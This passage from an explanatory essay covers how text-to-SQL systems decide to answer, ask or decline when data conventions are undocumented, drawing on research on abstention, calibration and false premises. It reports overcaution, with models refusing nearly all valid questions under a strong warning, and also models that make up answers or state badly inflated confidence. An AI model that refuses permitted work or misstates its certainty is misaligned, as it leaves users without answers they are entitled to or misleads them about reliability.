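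False alarms can do harm if an agent acts on them. ADP-MA also has a language model criticise each plan before the agent carries it out. On 100 simple database questions, the system got 61 right with this step and 68 without it, because the criticism led it to rewrite correct plans. The difference is small, so chance may explain part of it.

ADP-MA's monitor missed sentinel values, which are numbers such as 9999.99 that stand in for missing data. After running the system on all 105 KramaBench tasks, Khurana traced 18 failures to these values, which had distorted totals and averages. They set off no alarm because leaving them in a table does not change the number of rows or blanks. Khurana solved the problem by adding code that removes them before the analysis starts. That works for codes somebody has already recognised, but it would miss 99 used for an unknown age and could delete a real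 price of $9,999.99.

The alarm for blanks can even go off because an agent cleaned the data correctly. If a quarter of the entries in a column are 9999.99, used as a placeholder for missing values, replacing them with NULL raises the share of blanks by 25 percentage points and triggers a warning. If the agent instead includes them in an average, the result is wrong but there is no warning.

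## When a model should answer, ask or decline

Automatic checks can't explain a code that nobody has documented, so a model that meets one has to decide what to do about it. In the earlier example of the manager who asks how many cases are not closed, the answer is 40 if the 15 blank statuses mark new cases and 25 if they mark old, closed ones. A model has roughly five options:

| Response | In this case | Main cost |
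|---|---|---|
| Answer | "40" | If the guess is wrong, nobody finds out |
| Answer and state the assumption | "40, if a blank status marks a new case" | The reader has to notice the assumption and know whether it is true |
| Inspect the data further | Look up when the 15 cases began | Time and computing, possibly for nothing |
| Ask the people who keep the data | "What does a blank status mean?" | Somebody's time, and a delay |
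| Decline | "This table can't show how many cases are not closed" | The manager gets nothing, even if the guess would have been right |

Most text-to-SQL systems just answer the question. The one that LinkedIn built for its employees also lists its assumptions, which takes almost no extra effort and lets readers who know the data correct them. Other readers can't judge the assumptions, though, and the list is lost when somebody copies only the number into a presentation.

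Further inspection can settle the matter quickly. If all 15 blank cases began last week, they are probably new, but if they are spread over 20 years, the answer is still unclear. Systems like RADAR automate part of this work.

Sometimes one question to the right person is enough, as when the US Labor Department asked a state about the centenarians that human auditors had found in its unemployment records. The manager can explain what she means by "not closed", but a question about what a blank means has to go to the people who keep the data, since only they know.

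### What a wrong answer costs

A simple calculation shows when a guess is worth making. Suppose a right answer is worth 1, a wrong answer costs *c*, and silence is worth 0. If the chance of being right is *p*, answering earns on average

*p* − *c*(1 − *p*).

Answering beats silence when this is more than 0, which means that *p*(1 + *c*) has to be greater than *c*, or

*p* > *c* / (1 + *c*).

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the model should answer whenever its chance of being right is above 0.5. If a wrong answer does ten times as much harm as a right one does good, the chance has to be above 10/11, or about 0.91. Researchers call this Chow's rule, after C. K. Chow, who studied character recognition in the 1950s. *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (Song, Ward and colleagues, 2026) applies it to questions about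 hospital records, where a wrong laboratory value can hurt a patient.

Helwig's experiment with scrambled column names has sobering results under this rule. The table shows the value of each result per 100 questions. Rosetta's 86 percent accuracy on the questions it answered covers all conditions, including databases with readable names or full documentation, so only its results with all names scrambled can be compared with those of the model alone.

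| | Right | Wrong | Score if *c* = 1 | Score if *c* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, all names scrambled | 42 | 58 | −16 | −538 |
| Rosetta, all names scrambled | 18.75 | 6.25 | +12.5 | −43.8 |
| Rosetta, all conditions together | 50.8 | 8.3 | +42.5 | −32.2 |
| A system that never answers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When *c* is 1, the model alone does worse than declining every question, and Rosetta does better. When *c* is 10, declining every question beats all of them, because even 86 percent accuracy is below the 91 percent needed to break even. Complete documentation for every column raised Rosetta's accuracy to 89 percent, still too low. In a larger version of the study, with 19 databases, documentation raised it to 91 percent, about the break-even point.

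The rule applies to each answer separately, so Rosetta could still answer some questions when mistakes are serious, even though its average accuracy is 86 percent. It made no mistakes on two of the 11 databases but was right only 56 percent of the time on another. If its confidence scores were reliable, it could use a higher confidence threshold and still answer the questions it was almost certain to get right.

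The result also assumes that declining carries no penalty. If declining carries a penalty of *d*, for instance because the manager then makes a worse guess, the threshold for answering falls to (*c* − *d*)/(1 + *c*). With *c* at 10 and *d* at 1, the threshold is 0.82, so answers that are right 86 percent of the time are worth giving.

Asking is often better than answering or declining. If asking lowers the score by *a* and the keeper's reply leads to the right answer, asking scores 1 − *a*, which beats answering whenever *p* is below 1 − *a*/(1 + *c*). With *c* at 10 and *a* at 0.2, a model should ask unless it is more than 98 percent sure. This assumes that the database has a keeper who knows the answer and replies in time to be useful. At the company with the Turkish and English personnel database, staff used to wait more than two days for an answer from the IT department, so *a* can be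 large.

Rosetta asked for confirmation on 283 of its 1,082 attempts, and 41 percent of the queries it drafted for those 283 were correct. Answering them all would have produced more wrong answers than right ones, while declining them all would have discarded more than 100 correct queries.

### Scoring and monitoring

A benchmark that only counts right answers rewards guessing, since a wrong answer scores the same as none. *TrustSQL* (2024) introduced a score that penalizes mistakes. A system earns a point for a right answer or for refusing a question that the database cannot answer. It gets nothing for refusing a question it could have answered, and it loses a set number of points for any wrong answer. The benchmark uses penalties of 0, 10 and N, where N is the number of questions in the test. With a penalty of N, a single mistake can cancel every point a system has earned.

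The best design depended on the penalty. Among systems built on commercial models, the best system at a penalty of 0 screened out unanswerable questions and wrote queries for the rest. At the two higher penalties, the best system also checked the finished queries for errors, which screening the questions can't catch, and withheld doubtful queries.

Song and colleagues use the same score to test Sentinel, which monitors an agent as it writes queries, looks at the results and tries again. Sentinel's two small text classifiers use the record of this work, including error messages and empty results. One estimates whether the database can answer the question, and the other whether the agent's answer will be right. Sentinel can refuse before the agent starts, stop it partway, or withhold the finished answer if its estimated chance of being right is below Chow's bar.

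The test used 2,101 questions about an intensive-care database. With GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, raising the penalty had this effect:

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Required chance of being right | Questions answered | Answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | none | 84% | 48% |
| 1 | 50% | 38% | 73% |
| 4 | 80% | 17% | 86% |
| 9 | 90% | 3% | 95% |

The larger GPT-4o did no better when the penalty for a wrong answer was high. Without the monitor, 46 percent of its answers were wrong, and it scored −3.02 per question at a penalty of 9. With the monitor it scored +0.03, the same as a system that refuses every question, because Sentinel estimated that only three answers had more than a 90 percent chance of being right. If a mistake really is nine times as bad as a right answer is good, the hospital is better off without the other answers, even though a tool that answers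 almost nothing is of little use to it.

Sentinel's estimates had to be corrected before they were useful. Of the GPT-4o-mini answers that the unadjusted classifier scored above 0.9, only 71 percent were right. The team adjusted the scores using a separate set of questions with known answers. The team tested Sentinel on only one database, and a new agent would need a newly trained monitor.

A bigger concern for undocumented conventions is that Sentinel works best on agents that fail in obvious ways. It was most accurate on two weak models, one whose attempts filled with error messages and one that quickly made up answers, and least accurate on GPT-4o and the verbose Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-4o's failures looked much like its successes. In one example, the question was about a patient's current hospital stay, but the agent's query also included all the patient's earlier stays. Such a query runs without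 errors and returns a believable value. Song and colleagues expect Sentinel's signal to weaken as agents improve.

*LatentRefusal* (Ren, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that decides whether to refuse a question before the model writes anything. As a language model reads a question and a schema, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers, called internal states. Ren and colleagues trained a small program to estimate from the states of one middle layer how likely the question is to be answerable. If the estimate is too low, the system refuses. The check adds about 2 milliseconds.

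The method's F1 score combines the share of its refusals that were justified with the share of unanswerable questions it refused. Across four sets of questions, the score averaged 88.5 percent with one small open model and 88.8 percent with another, about 4 to 6 points above the best alternative. One of the four sets tests reading comprehension and has no databases. The method needs labelled examples of answerable and unanswerable questions, and access to a model's internal states, which companies that sell models online do not normally provide.

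LatentRefusal mainly looks for a mismatch between question and schema, such as a request for a column that does not exist. The manager's question about cases that aren't closed has no such mismatch. The database has a status column containing the word "closed", so the program would probably let the question through.

### Error limits and the labels behind them

None of these systems guarantees a particular error rate. Conformal prediction, a family of methods, does so by using past cases with known answers to limit errors in new ones. For example, an agency might want its system to give wrong answers to no more than 10 percent of questions. It runs the system on 999 past questions with known answers and records the system's confidence in each answer. It then sets the lowest confidence threshold that would have let through at most 99 wrong answers. The method adds one imaginary mistake as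 a safety margin, so the calculation is (99 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 10 percent. If new questions come from the same mixture as the old ones, the chance of a wrong answer is on average no higher than 10 percent.

The limit applies to wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the system declines. Rosetta gave 90 wrong answers in 1,082 attempts, or 8.3 percent, which would satisfy a 10 percent limit. But 14 percent of the answers it gave were wrong, so it fails Chow's rule when *c* is 10. An agency that wants to limit the share of wrong answers among those it receives needs a different guarantee.

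*Reliable Text-to-SQL with Adaptive Abstention* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies conformal methods to schema linking, the choice of tables and columns. Its system, RTS, uses a model that writes out table and column names piece by piece. The model's probability for each piece was close to 1 whether the piece was right or wrong, so it could not be used to detect errors. RTS instead checks the model's internal states for signs that the model is about to make a wrong choice, and the conformal method guarantees how often RTS will detect one.

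RTS can then stop, ask the user to confirm a table, or offer a list of candidates to a person or a stronger model. A little help is usually enough, because more than 90 percent of the faulty lists went wrong at only one or two points. With a person available to correct these errors, RTS picked almost exactly the right tables and columns on BIRD. Having the right tables and columns also improves the final query. A fairly small model answered 64.5 percent of BIRD questions correctly when given the whole schema and 72.4 percent when given only the right tables and columns, which was close to the best published score at the time.

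These results depend on the person knowing the answer. One of the paper's examples is a question about a type of education, and even the database's description doesn't make clear whether the right column is `EdOps` or `Rtype`. Most users wouldn't know either. The guarantee also covers only the choice of columns. Even if RTS correctly selected `status` for the manager's question, the query could still drop the 15 blanks.

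Conformal guarantees have a more general weakness, which *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, September 2026) measured. The guarantees rely on past answers labelled right or wrong. In text-to-SQL, the labels usually come from comparing a query's results with those of a reference query on one database, where a wrong query can match by luck.

The team built a simple system that could decline to answer. It wrote 50 queries for each question and used the share that returned the most common result as its confidence. The team used the usual automatic labels to set a 10 percent limit on wrong answers, then tested the system on 508 questions. For two of the four models they tried, two SQL experts judged the answers without seeing the automatic labels. By their judgment, the system gave wrong answers to 20.0 percent of questions with one model and 17.2 percent with the other,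 about twice the limit.

Stricter automatic labels did not solve the problem. Liu and colleagues also compared the queries on several databases, which catches more queries that match only by chance. The experts found that 15 to 18 percent of the answers this stricter test accepted were wrong, and that over 60 percent of those it rejected were correct. Some of the reference queries seemed to be faulty, as Jin and Zhu had found in other benchmarks.

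The mathematics of conformal prediction is sound, so the obvious remedy is better labels. An agency could ask the people who keep its data to label a few hundred real questions. SQL experts alone are not enough, because they could misread a blank status the same way the model does, and the misreading would then count as correct under the guarantee. The agency also needs new labels when the data or the questions change. A limit set on last year's questions may not hold for those from a newly merged office with its own codes.

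### Noticing a false premise

A system can decline or ask only if something makes it doubt the question. *PremiseSQL* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models notice when a question rests on a false or missing premise. Its 1,800 test questions came from Spider and BIRD, with one flaw introduced into each, usually by rewriting the question. For example, a question about the "person with id 5" has no single answer if the database doesn't make clear which kind of person is meant. A model may silently choose "actor" and write a query that runs.

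Sixteen models received both the flawed and the original questions under three sets of instructions. The plain version contains only the request for a query. The second adds a mild warning that the question may contain errors, and the third adds a strong warning that it does contain errors, even when it has none.

| Instructions | Flaws detected | Valid questions for which the model wrote a query |
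|---|---|---|
| No warning | 32% | 99% |
| "May contain errors" | 67% | 90% |
| "Contains errors" | 93% | 52% |

Without a warning, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, detected only 49 percent of the flaws. Newer models do somewhat better, as GPT-5.4 detected 26 percent and the later GPT-6.1 Sol detected 42 percent.

The most common practical objection to abstention is that a system that refuses too much is useless, and the last row illustrates this. Under the strong warning, the largest Qwen3.5 model detected 97 percent of the flaws but wrote a query for fewer than 1 percent of the valid questions, so the warning mostly made it refuse. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, since the warning was false for every valid question and they were partly following instructions. But a company that writes "be extremely careful, the data is full of errors" into its instructions may get a similar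 result.

A model can be careful without refusing everything. With the mild warning, Gemini 3.1 Pro detected 71 percent of the flaws and still wrote queries for 99.5 percent of the valid questions. DeepSeek V3.2 detected 90 percent but wrote queries for only 46 percent of the valid questions. Anyone who deploys such a system should test it on valid questions as well as flawed ones, because DeepSeek would look like the better choice on detection rate alone.

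Detection also depended heavily on the kind of flaw. With the mild warning, the models detected more than 90 percent of contradictions, such as two conditions that cannot both be true. They detected 61 percent of missing conditions, 24 percent of ambiguous wordings and 19 percent of cases where the user's intent was unclear. An undocumented convention is much more like these flaws than like a contradiction, because nothing visibly conflicts. In 73 percent of the 8,000 failures analysed, the model had added its own assumption to make the question answerable.

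Lin and colleagues count abstaining as the right response to a flawed question. That is reasonable for a contradiction, but for an ambiguous question, giving the most likely answer and stating the assumption behind it would often be more helpful. Much of the conflict between safety and usefulness comes from treating answering and refusing as the only options.

### Confidence in a shared mistake

Chow's rule needs a realistic estimate of the chance of being right, and models give poor estimates when asked. Voss (2026), in *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering*, put 2,000 questions about Wikipedia tables to five models from 2024 and 2025 and asked for their confidence in each answer. The stated confidence was 23 to 30 percentage points too high. GPT-4o's averaged 99.5 percent, but only 76 percent of its answers were right. A system that relied on the 99.5 percent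 figure would answer even when a mistake did nearly 200 times as much harm as a right answer did good. With an accuracy of 76 percent, answering is worthwhile only if *c* is below about 3.

Agreement between repeated attempts was a better guide to whether an answer was right. Voss gave the models the same table in four formats, including a web page and a comma-separated file. More than 85 percent of answers were right when all four agreed, compared with under 40 percent when fewer than three agreed.

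This seems to contradict Helwig's result on scrambled BIRD databases, where the model's answers agreed most when they were wrong. The difference is probably due to the tables. Wikipedia tables have readable headings, so many mistakes are slips in reading or arithmetic, which vary from one attempt to the next. When the headings are meaningless or misleading, the model makes the same wrong guess each time. Changing the table's format cannot help, because no format shows what the headings actually mean.

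An estimate of a model's reliability has to use evidence that could contradict the model, such as a second table with independent information or a reply from the people who keep the data. Averaging the model's assessments of itself over more attempts is not enough. Helwig's rule against descriptions supported only by the model's own reading follows the same principle.

### How often leading models guess

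Several of these experiments used old models, so they may not show whether current ones still guess when they don't know the answer. The best recent figures come from a test of factual recall, not of databases. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* consists of questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and non-answers.

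Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) put the rate at 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 percent for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. Google's Gemini 4 models guessed far less often, with rates of 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon, the lowest of any model tested.

These differences matter a great deal when wrong answers are heavily penalized. Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 questions out of 100. The first answers 59 percent of the other 40 wrongly, or 23.6 on average, and the second answers 4 percent wrongly, or 1.6. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 10, the first model scores −176 and the second +44, even though they know the same number of answers.

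A model that refused every question would have a rate of zero, so the benchmark's main score adds points for right answers and subtracts points for wrong ones, which amounts to setting *c* at 1. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest score, 54. Claude Fable 5.1 had the most right answers, at 68 percent, but scored 46 because it also gave more wrong ones.

Developers can reduce guessing quickly. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the guessing rate had fallen from 92 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 percent for GPT-6 Astra, without a loss of accuracy. The rate for GPT-6.2 Astra is 59 percent, but it may not guess more than GPT-6 Astra, because Artificial Analysis removed the easiest questions from the test in October.

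A model that reports it can't recall an obscure date may still guess what a database column means. A column name like `status` seems self-explanatory, so the model may not detect that it is missing information.

### A reply about suspicious dates

A good reply often combines several of the five options. In this invented case, a manager at a benefits agency asks on 5 December 2026 how many people aged 100 or older the agency is paying. The obvious query is:

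```
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM claimants
WHERE birth_date <= '1926-12-05'
  AND payment_status = 'current'
```

It returns 1,312. A model that stopped there would have answered the question as written, and the manager might have opened a fraud investigation. Counting how often each birth date occurs takes one more query, and comparing the dates with another table takes a third. The model could then reply:

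> The agency is probably paying about 72 people aged 100 or older. A simple count gives 1,312, but 1,240 of those people have the same recorded date of birth, 1 January 1900, which would make them 126. No other date of birth in the table occurs more than 31 times, and all 1,240 records came from the Northern office's old system in 2009. For 310 of them, the identity documents table has a different date of birth, which puts every one of those people under 80. The figure of 72 assumes that 1 January 1900 is a placeholder. Some of the other 930 people could still be over 100, because I found no second date for them. The data dictionary doesn't mention this date, and I can't tell whether clerks used it when a date of birth was missing or to mark something else, such as a claim under investigation. Someone who worked with the Northern office's system could explain what the date means, but the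 agency would need the 930 people's identity documents to find out how old they are. Until then, I'd ask the agency not to treat the date as evidence of fraud or stop anyone's payments because of it.
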